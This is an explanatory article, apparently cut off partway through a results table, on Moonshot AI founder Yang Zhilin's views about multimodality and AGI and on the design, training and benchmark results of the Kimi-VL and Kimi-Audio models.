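# Yang Zhilin on multimodality and AGI, and Moonshot's Kimi-VL and Kimi-Audio models

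## What Yang Zhilin has said about multimodality and AGI

Yang Zhilin is a Chinese computer scientist and the founder and chief executive of Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi chatbot. According to a 2026 Caixin Global profile, he studied at Tsinghua University, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, and interned at Google Brain and Meta. He left his first start-up, Recurrent AI, in early 2023 to create Moonshot. Researchers know him best for Transformer-XL and XLNet, two language-model papers from 2019. Moonshot aims to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Yang has argued that such a system must handle images, video and sound as well as text, and has suggested that a model which cannot produce a kind of data may not have learned it well. In April 2025 Moonshot released two models relevant to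 this idea: Kimi-VL, which interprets images and video, and Kimi-Audio, which interprets and generates speech. Whether they support it depends on exactly what he claimed, and his wording is more careful than this summary.

Researchers call each kind of data a modality, and a model that handles more than one is multimodal. A language model works on tokens, which are pieces of text about the length of a short word or part of a word. A program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens. In training by next-token prediction, the model receives a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token that could come next. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that did come next. To write, the system picks a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Models that produce output this way are called autoregressive.

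Pictures and sounds do not come in such pieces. A picture is a grid of numbers, and a recording is a long wave. One common solution is an encoder, a part of the model that turns the picture or sound into numbers the language model can process alongside text. The system can then answer questions about the picture, which is called understanding. Making a new picture is called generation, and it requires different training. Yang's argument depends on this difference. A model that only answers questions learns to predict the words of the answer, and its training typically does not require it to predict the picture.

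### Prediction as compression

Yang set out his views most fully in two interviews published in February 2024. Overseas Unicorn, a Chinese publication about technology companies, published the first on 21 February, and ChinaTalk translated it into English as *Moonshot AI's AGI Vision*. Zhang Xiaojun of Tencent News conducted the second, which appeared on 29 February, two weeks after OpenAI first showed Sora, a model that generates video from text. Moonshot was raising money at the time, so Yang was speaking both as a researcher and as a founder with a company to promote.

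Yang starts from the equivalence between prediction and compression in information theory. A file compressor saves space by giving likely symbols shorter codes than unlikely ones. If a model gives a symbol probability p, the best code for it takes −log₂ p bits. Better prediction therefore means a smaller file, and the loss that training reduces is the average code length. Yang's examples show how much code length can vary. When a user asks for the capital of China, a model can put 99% on the first character of "Beijing", which then takes about 0.015 bits to encode. The next word in a novel is harder to predict, and if a thousand words are equally likely, encoding any one of them takes about ten bits. In an arithmetic sequence, the first two numbers determine all the others, so encoding the rest with a perfect model takes no more bits.

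Yang told Zhang that a video model likewise learns how probable each possible video is, which amounts to lossless compression and is essentially the same as next-token prediction. Video models compress the raw world, while text models compress human behaviour, which has passed through the brain, the only thing in the world that he thought could produce intelligence. The distinction is not strict, since people also make videos and put some of their intelligence into them. He expected AI to end up learning from a mix of both.

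Yang said that generation may not be the purpose at all, and that a model that compresses well enough will generate well as a result. He then asked whether a model that cannot generate could still compress very well, and called this "open to doubt" (存疑). He added that possibly (有可能) "very good generation is a necessary condition for very good compression". This is a conjecture about compression and does not mention AGI.

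Yang was firmer on architecture. Zhang suggested that Google's Gemini, which could take in images, might matter more than Sora. Yang replied that both mattered, but that the field would ultimately need to combine these abilities in one model, and that nobody yet knew how because no validated architecture existed. He thought Sora's design modelled video very well but offered no clear way to become a general-purpose computer. When Zhang asked whether one model would do everything or many specialised models would share the work, Yang chose the single model.

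In the Overseas Unicorn interview, Yang said that an architecture deserves more computing power only if it is both scalable, meaning that it improves as it grows, and general. BERT, a popular language model in 2019, was not general enough, because no amount of scaling would have enabled it to write an article. Yang saw the same problem in diffusion models, which produce a picture by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. In ChinaTalk's translation, he said that "even if you scaled it to the heavens, it could never be AGI", and the Chinese is just as categorical. Autoregressive models sacrificed some efficiency for generality, and he said that Moonshot had begun work on multimodal models of this type before they became fashionable.

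He had doubts about tokenizers, though. ChinaTalk's translation has him saying that "eventually tokenizers won't be needed at all", while another English translation adds a "perhaps". The weaker reading fits better, because the remark directly follows 不一定, "not necessarily", and in their introduction the interviewers claim only that tokenizers may not prove essential. His proposed replacement was long context, the ability to take in a great deal of material at once, which would let a model read raw pixels or bytes. This was a distant prospect, since a colour picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels contains three million numbers and Kimi then accepted 200,000 Chinese characters. Yang imagined that today's problems would disappear with a context of a billion tokens. Read byte by byte, a context of that size would hold about 14 seconds of uncompressed video at the same resolution. Still, Yang saw long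 context partly as a means to multimodality, which explains why Moonshot put its early effort into long documents.

In the same interview, Yang described AGI technology as three layers. The bottom layer is next-token prediction at ever larger scale. The middle layer consists of two unsolved problems: how to represent everything in one common form, and how AI can improve itself once human data runs short. He put long context, planning, agents and the generation of different modalities in the top layer, as results of progress on those two problems. ChinaTalk translates his comment on the common representation as "Architecture actually solves this problem", which reads as if someone had already solved it. The Chinese means that this is the problem architecture is there to solve.

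Yang also had a practical reason for wanting more modalities. He expected developers to run short of text in 2024 and thought multimodal data would delay the shortage by one to two years; the translations agree on the figure. This reason also bears on generation, though Yang did not spell out the connection. Most video comes without a written description, so a model that learns only to predict words can learn little from it. To use such video in bulk, developers need a training task that requires only the video, and predicting the video is the obvious candidate.

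Zhang asked what would follow long context. Yang named two milestones: a "truly unified world model" that brings the modalities together in a scalable and general architecture, and AI that keeps improving without human data. He estimated that both would take two to three years, possibly less, and expected "some degree of AGI" within three. The three-year period ends in February 2027. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, natively supports visual understanding, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026). Visual understanding is only part of what he described, and the forecast is hard to assess because he never said what would count as a unified world model.

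### LeCun's objection

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta and a co-author of Yang's from his doctoral years, had published the opposite view on social media on 18 February 2024. He wrote that modelling the world for action by generating pixels is "wasteful and doomed to failure". He argued that generation works for text because text has a finite number of symbols, so a model can handle uncertainty by giving each symbol a probability. Nobody can list every possible next frame of a video. LeCun called handling uncertainty in predictions of continuous, high-dimensional input "simply intractable".

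Zhang put this to Yang in a Chinese version that was broader than the original, because it left out the words "for action", and milder, because it translated "intractable" as 非常棘手 ("very thorny"). Yang replied with the compression argument that a model that compresses well enough can explain everything in the world that can be explained. Zhang later raised LeCun's doubt that language models could ever acquire real knowledge of the world. Yang saw no fundamental bottleneck, only a range of tokens that was still too narrow, and agreed that LeCun was exaggerating the limitations. He put the chance that scaling would ultimately fail at about zero.

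None of this fully answers the point about uncertainty. Yang came closer in the Overseas Unicorn interview, though he was not discussing LeCun there. He said that a picture takes more bits than a text because it contains more chaos. If a drinking glass might be green or red, for example, the model should learn its shape and just assign probabilities to the colour.

For an ideal model this works. Randomness in the data adds the same amount to the loss whatever the model learns, so it does no harm. Real models have limited capacity, and pictures are full of detail that is predictable but of little use, such as the grain of a table top. A training procedure that counts bits rewards a model for learning the grain, and may reward it more than for learning how many people are sitting at the table. A robot that has to pick up the glass needs neither the grain nor the exact colour. LeCun's word "wasteful"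 refers to this use of capacity. Yang's reply describes what happens once the compression is good enough, but not what is needed to get there. He had already conceded that the autoregressive approach sacrifices efficiency, so the disagreement is largely about how much efficiency matters, which an interview cannot settle.

### From compression to AGI

Suppose Yang's conjecture is right and very good compression does require very good generation. It still does not follow that AGI requires generation.

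Part of the conjecture is close to true by definition. A lossless compressor of the kind he describes assigns a probability to every possible picture, so it can in principle generate pictures by sampling from those probabilities. The problem is the words "very good", as a well-known counterexample from work on generative models shows. Suppose a system uses an excellent model of pictures once in a hundred times and otherwise produces random noise. It gives any real picture at least a hundredth of the probability that the excellent model gives it, so its code is at most log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, longer. That is negligible when a detailed picture takes many thousands of bits. The system therefore compresses almost as well as the excellent model, yet 99 of every 100 pictures it produces are noise. The example is contrived and contains a good generator, so it leaves the general idea behind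 Yang's remark intact. But it shows that the quality of a model's output is an unreliable gauge of how well the model compresses.

The argument has a larger gap between compression and AGI. It assumes that general intelligence requires near-lossless compression of images and sound, a premise Yang did not defend. There is some reason to doubt it, since most people recognise a friend's face at once but could not draw it, and people blind from birth do intellectual work at every level. Yang could reply, perhaps correctly, that the brain constantly predicts what it will see or hear, even in people who cannot draw. That would support prediction as a way of learning, which is a weaker claim than that intelligence requires the ability to produce finished pictures.

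AGI must also be multimodal in a simple sense, because human work includes reading charts and designing posters, and a system that could do neither would fall short of the definition. A company could meet that requirement by attaching a separate image generator to a language model. Yang makes the more interesting claim that learning to model video improves a model's other abilities. He told Zhang that joining something like Sora to a language model might even improve its understanding of multimodal input. Researchers could test this by training the same model with and without the generation task and comparing how well each version understands that input. The interviews report no such experiment, so they are good evidence of how Yang reasoned and where he meant to take the company, but not of whether he was right.

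### What he said later

Yang once said outright that multimodality was necessary. At a press event reported on 19 November 2024 by the Chinese technology outlet Aifaner, someone asked why Moonshot had not been working on it while Sora was about to launch. He said that several multimodal features were in internal testing, and that thinking and interaction would be the most important abilities for AI from then on. His words in translation were "I think multimodal is definitely necessary", and the Chinese, 肯定是必要的, is equally strong. In the same sentence he said that thinking determines the upper limit.

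His reason had changed since February, and he did not mention compression or generation in this answer. He said a model needs to be able to see because it cannot interact without vision, and interaction is a necessary condition. He considered thinking far more important. His rule of thumb was to ask whether labelling the training examples for an ability takes someone with a doctorate or whether anyone could do it. The ability that needs the rarer people is the limit on AI. Describing what is in a photograph would rank low by that standard.

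Moonshot's product decisions also show that generation could wait. Yang said at that event that he had decided around February or March 2024 to concentrate on Kimi, during the same weeks he was discussing Sora with Zhang. The products the company stopped investing in included Noisee, a video generator. Yang gave focus and a small staff as his reasons, so the decision does not show that he had lost faith in generation.

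In February 2024 Yang had looked to multimodal data to relieve the shortage of good data, but by 2025 this argument had weakened as well. *Yang Zhilin’s Vision*, ThakiCloud's summary of his thinking about Kimi K2, the large language model Moonshot released in July 2025, attributes to him the finding that multimodal data "doesn't significantly boost textual 'IQ'", though the wording may not be his. The finding fits what he said elsewhere about K2. In an interview condensed in The AI Corner's newsletter *Yang Zhilin's Agent Playbook*, he called the shortage of good data an objective fact. His remedies were reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, and an optimizer (the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters) that extracts about twice as much from each token. None of the newsletter's ten points concerns multimodality. It quotes him as saying that AGI "may be a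 direction", with no single step at which one arrives, which suggests a looser idea of the goal than his three-year forecast did. The exact wording is unreliable, however, because the newsletter's quotations contain errors such as "Cloud" for "Claude".

In his two talks of 2026, Yang put efficiency, memory and agents first. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) reports that at a Beijing summit on 10 January he presented token efficiency and long context as the way to stronger agents, models that carry out long tasks with software tools. The account doesn't mention multimodality, but it is only a few paragraphs long, so the omission is weak evidence. On 18 March, Beijing time, he spoke at the chipmaker Nvidia's conference, where he laid out a roadmap of token efficiency, long context and swarms of agents working in parallel, according to the Chinese journalist 李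 (2026) in *月之暗面Kimi杨植麟 GTC 2026 演讲*.

Yang's most useful remark in favor of multimodality comes from that March talk, where for once he cited a measurement. Moonshot had trained Kimi K2.5 on text and images together, and 李 reports that reinforcement learning on visual tasks then raised its scores on text-only tests of knowledge and reasoning by about 2.1%. This need not contradict the earlier remark about textual "IQ", which concerned adding multimodal data, because the gain came from a later stage of training with rewards. The gain is small, but it lends some support to the view that one modality can help another. Since it came from practice in understanding images, it doesn't support the view that a model must generate images in order to understand them.

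Over these two years, Yang called multimodality necessary for interaction but ranked it below thinking. He said the field would eventually need a single model for all modalities, but about generation he said nothing stronger than "possibly".

His view of open models changed more visibly. In February 2024 he told Zhang that open models trailed closed ones and would probably continue to. He said a company with a leading model would most likely have no good reason to publish it. In his view, the companies that published were those that had fallen behind, or those releasing small models to disrupt the market, which had no value to their owners anyway. Moonshot published two small models, Kimi-VL and Kimi-Audio, in April 2025, and the far larger K2 that July. By March 2026 Yang was promising to stay with open source. If his 2024 reasoning still held in April 2025, the release of the two small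 models does not suggest that Moonshot regarded them as its main route to AGI.

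## How Kimi-VL works and what Moonshot's tests found

Kimi-VL takes in text, images and video, and replies only in text. Moonshot released it in April 2025 with open weights, so anyone can download its parameters and run it. *Kimi-VL Technical Report* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2025) lists Yang among the core contributors. The model has three parts: an image encoder called MoonViT, a language model called Moonlight, and a small network, the projector, that converts the encoder's output into the form Moonlight uses.

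### From picture to tokens

MoonViT has about 400 million parameters. Moonshot started training it from SigLIP, a Google model trained to match pictures with captions. SigLIP takes images of one fixed size, and systems built on such encoders often squash a large picture to fit or cut it into tiles, which can ruin small print or split a table. MoonViT processes each picture at its own resolution, cutting it into square patches and arranging them in one long row, like words in a language model's input. Patches from pictures of different sizes can share a row, a technique called packing, and MoonViT compares each patch only with patches from the same picture.

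A row of patches no longer shows which patch was above which, so MoonViT adds position information in two ways. The first is a table, inherited from SigLIP's design, that holds a learned set of numbers for each place in a grid. In the April model the grid is 64 by 64, according to *Kimi-VL-A3B-Instruct vision encoder and projector for Kornia*, a copy of the encoder converted for another software library. The software stretches or shrinks the table by interpolation to fit pictures of other sizes. This preserves what SigLIP had learned, but the stretched table becomes less precise as pictures get larger. Moonshot therefore also added rotary position embeddings, which rotate each patch's numbers by angles that depend on its row and column, so that the result of comparing two patches depends on how far apart they are in each direction.

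The patches are 14 pixels on a side in both Moonshot AI's image-processing code and the copy of MoonViT in vLLM, a program for running models. A picture of 1,792 by 1,792 pixels therefore gives 128 rows of 128 patches, or 16,384 patches. The system then joins each two-by-two block of neighbouring patches into one longer list of numbers, leaving 4,096 lists. The projector, a two-layer network, converts each list to the length Moonlight takes as input, and Moonlight processes the results as 4,096 tokens.

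That is the largest picture the updated version of June 2025 accepts at full size. The limit is four times that of the original April release, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi-VL* code repository. The April model would first shrink the same picture to 896 by 896 pixels and pass on only 1,024 tokens, so it may lose fine print that the June version can read. Yang had hoped that a model with a long enough context could one day read raw pixels. This picture contains about 9.6 million colour values, and Kimi-VL still depends on an encoder to reduce them.

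Kimi-VL receives video as a series of still frames, without the soundtrack. The example code in Moonshot AI's *Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking-2506* (2025), a blog post about the June version, takes one frame per second, shrinks it to at most 448 pixels on the longer side and puts a timestamp before it. A widescreen frame of that size takes 144 tokens, so Kimi-VL's context of 131,072 tokens has room for about 900 frames, or 15 minutes of video. To fit an hour-long lecture, the user would have to take about one frame every four seconds.

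Moonlight is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its layers contain 64 small networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. The model stores 16 billion parameters but activates only 2.8 billion per token, so it needs about as much computation as an ordinary 3-billion-parameter model. A computer must still hold all 16 billion in memory. Du and colleagues report that Kimi-VL processed training data about 60% faster than a conventional 7-billion-parameter vision-language model.

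### Training

Moonlight had learned from 5.2 trillion tokens of text before Moonshot connected it to an encoder. Kimi-VL's own training then took another 4.4 trillion tokens in four stages. In the first, Moonshot trained MoonViT on pictures paired with text, which included captions, the positions of objects and any writing in the picture. The loss had two parts:

L = L_SigLIP + 2 × L_caption

The SigLIP loss trains the encoder to match pictures with texts. A batch of 1,000 pictures and their 1,000 texts has a million possible pairings, and the model is trained to tell the 1,000 correct ones from the rest. The caption loss is ordinary next-token prediction, in which a small text decoder receives MoonViT's output and predicts the accompanying text. Matching can succeed on the gist of a picture alone, but the decoder can't write out a scanned page unless the encoder has preserved every word.

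This stage used 2 trillion tokens, plus 0.1 trillion to fit MoonViT and the projector to Moonlight. All three parts then trained together on 1.4 trillion tokens of text and multimodal data, followed by 0.6 trillion tokens of higher-quality material. Training on the last 0.3 trillion tokens, which included long documents and videos, extended the context from 8,192 tokens to 131,072.

A language model trained for a long time on captions can get worse at mathematics or code, and Moonshot took several steps to prevent this. It left Moonlight's parameters unchanged while training the encoder to work with them. It began joint training with text alone, drawn from the same mix as before, and gradually raised the share of multimodal data. It also included many documents that alternate text and pictures, because it found that they helped maintain language ability. In the later fine-tuning on instructions,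 about half the tokens were text.

Du and colleagues say that joint training preserved the model's language ability, but they give no table of text-only scores to compare with Moonlight's. They may well be right, but readers can't tell from the report how much ability, if any, the model lost. They also claim only that adding vision did no harm, while the later report *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes gains in both text and vision from training them together.

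Text was the training target at every stage. MoonViT learned by matching and predicting text, and Moonlight learned to predict text with a picture as context. Kimi-VL was never trained to predict a missing image patch or the next frame of a video, and it cannot produce either. Its results therefore bear on whether one model can understand several modalities, but they cannot test Yang's conjecture about generation. If anything, they show how well a model can understand pictures without generating them.

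### The results of April 2025

Moonshot compared Kimi-VL with other small models and, for reference, with OpenAI's widely used GPT-4o. All of these models are now old. The model page *Kimi K3* lists 2.8 trillion parameters for Moonshot's July 2026 model, 175 times as many as Kimi-VL has.

The closest rival was Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba that activates about 2.6 times as many parameters. Kimi-VL scored higher on 19 of 24 benchmarks. It scored lower on MMMU, a collection of college-level questions with pictures (57.0% against 58.6%), on MathVision, a set of problems from mathematics competitions (21.4% against 25.1%), and on three tests of general visual ability.

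Five of the 19 wins were by less than one percentage point. On MMBench, for example, Kimi-VL won by 83.1% to 82.6%. The test has 2,974 questions, so a score at that level has a standard error of about 0.7 points from the choice of questions alone. In June, Du and colleagues added a table with slightly different figures, in which Kimi-VL loses on MMBench and ties on another test it had narrowly won, on reading text in images. Those figures give 17 wins, one tie and six losses.

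Kimi-VL won some tests by wide margins, scoring 78.5% against 65.0% on EgoSchema, a test on first-person video, and 64.5% against 56.0% on LongVideoBench, which asks about longer videos. It also did better on long documents and at finding buttons on a computer screen. These results are good evidence that Kimi-VL read video, documents and screens efficiently for its size, but weaker evidence that it was the better model overall.

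Kimi-VL beat GPT-4o on 11 benchmarks, tied on one and lost on 12. GPT-4o was well ahead on MMMU, with 69.1%. Kimi-VL's most striking wins were in operating a computer. On OSWorld, which gives a model tasks to carry out in real software, Kimi-VL completed 8.22% of them and GPT-4o completed 5.03%. On WindowsAgentArena, a similar test, Kimi-VL scored 10.4% and GPT-4o 9.4%, but according to a footnote, the GPT-4o figure came from an earlier paper that used a separate program to interpret the screen. Because the set-ups differed, such a small gap does not establish which model was better.

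The widest gap between Kimi-VL and GPT-4o was on ScreenSpot-V2, which tests whether a model can locate an item on a screen. Kimi-VL scored 92.8% and GPT-4o 18.1%. Moonshot had trained Kimi-VL on large numbers of screenshots paired with positions and actions, so the test closely resembled its training. That is a legitimate way to build a useful product, but it makes the result a poor measure of how well the model understands images in general.

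Moonshot chose the benchmarks and the competing models, and its published figures do not always agree. The report gives Qwen2.5-VL-7B 86.8% on ScreenSpot-V2, but the model page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-VL-A3B-Instruct*, gives 84.2%. The differences are mostly small and do not all favour Kimi-VL, so they look more like the result of repeated runs or mistakes than an attempt to mislead, but they are a reason to ignore any lead of a point or less.

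Du and colleagues also tested whether the model could find a fact hidden in a long input. It found every one in inputs of up to 65,536 tokens. Between that length and the maximum, recall fell to 87.0% for text and 91.7% for video. Finding one planted fact is easier than reasoning over a whole document, so the model's usable context is probably shorter than these figures suggest. The researchers say its long-context ability is insufficient for some uses. They attribute this to its attention layers, the parts that relate tokens to each other, which are only as large as those of a 3-billion-parameter model.

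### The thinking versions

In April Moonshot also released Kimi-VL-Thinking, which writes out a series of reasoning steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. A model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token, so a longer chain lets it do more computation and store intermediate results. The picture's tokens stay in the context, so the model can use them at every step.

Moonshot's blog post gives an example from the June version. The picture shows an addition equation with two empty boxes on each side, and the user asks which of the numbers 1, 3, 4, 5 and 7 is left over. The model lists the sums of all the pairs, finds that 1 + 7 and 3 + 5 both make 8, checks for another match and answers 4.

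To teach the model to do this, Moonshot began with questions that had known answers. It used Kimi k1.5, a stronger model of its own, to write several long solutions to each question, and discarded those that reached a wrong answer. Kimi-VL then learned to predict the remaining solutions token by token, so some of its skill comes from k1.5.

The next step was reinforcement learning. In each round, the model tried a batch of problems itself, and Moonshot adjusted the parameters to maximise

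E[r(x, y, y*)] − τ · KL(π_new ‖ π_old)

Here x is the problem, y is the model's final answer and y* is the correct one. The reward r is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and E is the average over many attempts. Because r depends only on the final answer, a sound chain of thought with a slip at the end scores 0 and a lucky guess scores 1. Moonshot also penalized excessively long responses.

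The second term is a penalty for changing too much at once. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new model's probabilities for its responses have moved from those of the model at the start of the round. τ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the old model answers a problem correctly half the time. The best trade-off between reward and penalty raises this to about 73% if τ is 1, and to about 88% if τ is 0.5. The new model then becomes the old model for the next round, so the penalty limits how much the model changes in each round but not how much it changes over many rounds.

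Two months later Moonshot released an improved version, Kimi-VL-Thinking-2506, and it has since marked the first one as deprecated. Du and colleagues report these scores, all percentages:

| Benchmark | Standard model | First thinking version | June 2025 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathVision (competition mathematics) | 21.4 | 36.8 | 56.9 |
| MMMU (college-level questions) | 57.0 | 61.7 | 64.0 |
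| MMBench (general visual ability) | 82.9 | 76.0 | 84.4 |
| RealWorldQA (everyday scenes) | 68.1 | 64.0 | 70.0 |
| Video-MME, with subtitles | 72.7 | 66.0 | 71.9 |

The first thinking version scored 15.4 points higher on MathVision than the standard model, with the same number of parameters and the same limit on image size. Poor reasoning must have limited the standard model on those problems more than poor image perception did. This fits Yang's remark of November 2024 that thinking determines the upper limit. When Moonshot capped the chain of reasoning at about 1,000 tokens, the MathVision score was only 18.7%, below the standard model's, probably because the cap cut off many chains before they reached an answer. The score rose steadily to 36.8% at 16,000 tokens. On MathVista, an easier set of mathematical problems with pictures, 4,000 tokens were enough.

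But the first thinking version got worse at simpler tasks. It lost almost seven points on both MMBench and Video-MME, so training the model to reason about images had made it less reliable at identifying what was in them. The June version recovered nearly all of these losses and gained another 20 points on MathVision, with reasoning chains about 20% shorter on average. Moonshot had changed several things at once, including training MoonViT further on larger images, and the report does not separate their effects. The larger images probably explain much of the rise from about 35% to 52.8% on ScreenSpot-Pro, which uses detailed screenshots of professional software, but they are less likely to explain the gain in mathematics.

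Kimi-VL's score improved much less on MMMU than on MathVision. The June version beat Kimi k1.5 on MathVision, by 56.9% to 38.6%, but still trailed it on MMMU, by 64.0% to 70.0%. MMMU's college-level questions require a lot of factual knowledge, and a small model can store less of it. Du and colleagues say that Kimi-VL is too small for highly specialised problems and for those that depend strongly on language, and that its reasoning could still improve on tasks with many steps.

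The June version's model page, *Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking-2506*, also has the text-only scores missing from the report. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the model scored 82.0%, ahead of the 78.4% scored by Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a larger Alibaba model. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, it scored 42.3%, behind the larger model's 46.0%. The larger model answered without a long chain of thought, so the comparison partly measures the value of thinking. Moonshot published no test comparing Kimi-VL with a text-only Moonlight given the same training in reasoning, which would be needed to show whether training on images improved or harmed Kimi-VL's performance on text.

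## How Kimi-Audio works and what Moonshot's tests found

Kimi-Audio takes in text, speech, music and other sounds, and answers in text, speech or both. Moonshot released it with open weights on 25 April 2025, according to the model's code repository, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-Audio* (2025). *Kimi-Audio Technical Report* (Ding, Ju and colleagues, 2025) credits 39 people, including Yang. Kimi-Audio is closer than Kimi-VL to the single model Yang had in mind, because it can also produce sound, whereas Kimi-VL can only write about pictures.

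### From a spoken question to a spoken answer

Suppose a user asks a ten-second question. Moonshot's server waits until the user stops speaking and then represents the recording in two ways.

The first is a series of tokens. Moonshot took its tokenizer from GLM-4-Voice, a speech model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Zeng, Du and colleagues made the tokenizer by adding two layers in the middle of the encoder of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model (*GLM-4-Voice*, 2024). The encoder turns sound into lists of numbers. One added layer averages neighbouring lists, leaving 12.5 for each second of sound. The other replaces each list with the closest entry in a learned codebook, and that entry's position is the token. The codebook has 16,384 entries, according to *UniAudio-Token* (2026), a paper on a newer tokenizer. That is 2¹⁴, so each token carries 14 bits and a second of speech takes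 175.

The ten-second question therefore becomes 125 tokens, or 1,750 bits. An uncompressed recording of it at 24,000 samples a second and 16 bits per sample would take 3.84 million bits, about 2,200 times as many. The tokenizer has to discard nearly all of that data, and its training determined what it kept. Zeng and colleagues trained it to transcribe speech, which required it to preserve the words but did little to make it preserve the speaker's voice or the traffic in the background.

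Moonshot also runs the recording through a second Whisper encoder to recover some of that detail. The encoder produces 50 lists of numbers a second, or 500 for the question, and a small network reduces them to 125. The system adds each of these 125 lists to the list of numbers that represents the matching token. These continuous features never pass through a codebook, so they can carry tone of voice, music and noise that the tokens lose.

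The lower layers of Kimi-Audio's language model process text and audio together. The network then splits into two branches, one that predicts the next text token and one that predicts the next audio token. Moonshot copied the shared layers and the text branch from Qwen2.5 7B, a text model from Alibaba, and started the audio branch from random values. At each step, each branch produces a token, and both tokens become input to the next step.

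Speech takes more tokens than text, so the text branch outputs blanks once it has finished. In one of Moonshot's sample replies, the model says "Of course, that's easy" in Chinese and then counts from one to ten. The reply is 21 characters long, including punctuation, but would need 75 audio tokens if spoken in six seconds. The audio branch starts six steps after the text branch because, in early tests, the model had trouble choosing a word and its sound at the same time.

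A detokenizer then turns the audio tokens into sound. Its first part produces a mel spectrogram, a grid that records how strong each band of frequencies is at each moment, with 50 columns for each second. It does this by flow matching, a method closely related to diffusion. In the usual form of flow matching, training takes a real spectrogram m, some random noise ε and a time t between 0 and 1, and mixes them:

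x_t = (1 − t) · ε + t · m

The network receives the mixture and the audio tokens, and learns to predict m − ε, the direction from the noise to the real spectrogram. If the noise in one cell of the grid is 2 and the true value is 10, then at t = 0.25 the mixture is 4 and the correct direction is 8. Following that direction for the remaining 0.75 adds 6 and arrives at 10. To generate speech, the network starts from pure noise and moves in small steps along the directions it predicts. A second network, the vocoder, converts the finished spectrogram into a sound wave. For a ten-second answer, 125 tokens become 500 spectrogram columns and then 240,000 audio samples.

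The detokenizer works in chunks of about a second, using earlier chunks as context, so that the user can start listening before the whole answer is ready. This caused breaks between chunks, because the network had no information about what came next. Moonshot fixed this by including about four tokens (0.32 seconds) from the following chunk and discarding the extra sound they produce. This delays only the first chunk.

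### Training

Moonshot collected about 13 million hours of audio from sources such as audiobooks, podcasts and interviews. At 12.5 tokens a second, that is 585 billion audio tokens. Moonshot trained the model on these tokens once, along with 585 billion tokens of text.

Most recordings had no transcripts, so Moonshot built a pipeline to make them. The first program removed noise and echo. It also removed music and environmental sounds, which the model was supposed to learn about, so Moonshot used the original recording half the time. A second program, PyAnnote, identified who was speaking when. It sometimes treated one person as several or put two people in the same segment, and Moonshot corrected this by comparing numerical voice profiles. The pipeline then joined neighbouring segments by the same speaker until they reached about 27 seconds.

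Whisper transcribed the English segments, and a Chinese model called Paraformer transcribed the Mandarin ones. Moonshot did not transcribe other languages. Paraformer supplies no punctuation, so the pipeline added a comma for a pause of half a second to a second and a full stop for a longer one. With 240 graphics processors, the pipeline could handle about 200,000 hours of audio a day, so the full collection would take 65 days.

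Pre-training combined seven tasks, and the weights show how much each one counted:

| Task | What the model receives | What it learns to predict | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | Text | The next text token | 7 |
| Audio only | Audio tokens | The next audio token | 1 |
| Recognition | Speech | Its transcript | 1 |
| Synthesis | A transcript | Its audio tokens | 1 |
| Continuation in audio | A segment of a recording | The next segment's audio tokens | 1 |
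| Continuation in text | A segment of a recording | The next segment's transcript | 1 |
| Continuation in both | A segment of a recording | Both of these | 2 |

Ordinary text has half the total weight, probably to preserve Qwen2.5's abilities. Tasks that involve predicting audio have five fourteenths. The audio-only task is the closest either April model comes to what Yang described, because it applies next-token prediction to recordings without transcripts.

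Moonshot then fine-tuned the model on about 300,000 hours of audio with instructions. For recognition and understanding, it relied mainly on public datasets, plus 55,000 hours of its own transcribed speech. For the conversation data, language models wrote the users' questions, and Kimi-TTS, Moonshot's speech synthesis system, read them aloud in voices from a set of more than 125,000. For the replies, a voice actor recorded over 20 styles and emotions at five levels of intensity, and Kimi-TTS imitated the recordings. Another program converted other people's speech into the actor's voice to cover accents and styles the actor could not perform. Moonshot also fine-tuned the detokenizer on this voice. Kimi-Audio can answer questions about music, but Moonshot tested only its speech output, and the published results do not show that it can produce music.

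### Recognition and understanding

The usual measure of speech recognition is the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. On the easier part of LibriSpeech, a collection of English audiobook recordings, Kimi-Audio's rate was 1.28%. The best of the four rivals, Alibaba's Qwen2-Audio, had 1.74%. On the harder part, Kimi-Audio had 2.42% and Qwen2-Audio 4.04%. Kimi-Audio also led on AISHELL-1, a set of Mandarin recordings, with 0.60% against 1.13% for Qwen2.5-Omni, a newer Alibaba model. Of the ten recognition results in the report, Kimi-Audio had the lowest error rate in eight and tied for the lowest in one. It lost on the English part of a multilingual test called Fleurs, where Qwen2.5-Omni had 4.17% and Kimi-Audio 4.44%.

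The tests of understanding covered music, everyday sounds and emotion in speech. These are the scores in percent:

| Test | Kimi-Audio | Best rival | In Kimi-Audio's fine-tuning data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMAU, music questions | 61.68 | 62.16 | No |
| MMAU, sound questions | 73.27 | 69.07 | No |
| MMAU, speech questions | 60.66 | 53.92 | No |
| ClothoAQA (questions about everyday sounds) | 71.24 | 72.86 | Yes |
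| VocalSound (coughs, laughs and similar) | 94.85 | 93.82 | Yes |
| Nonspeech7k (non-speech human sounds) | 93.93 | 87.17 | Yes |
| MELD (emotion in speech) | 59.13 | 51.23 | Yes |
| TUT2017 (where a recording was made) | 65.25 | 43.27 | Yes |
| CochlScene (where a recording was made) | 79.84 | 63.82 | Yes |

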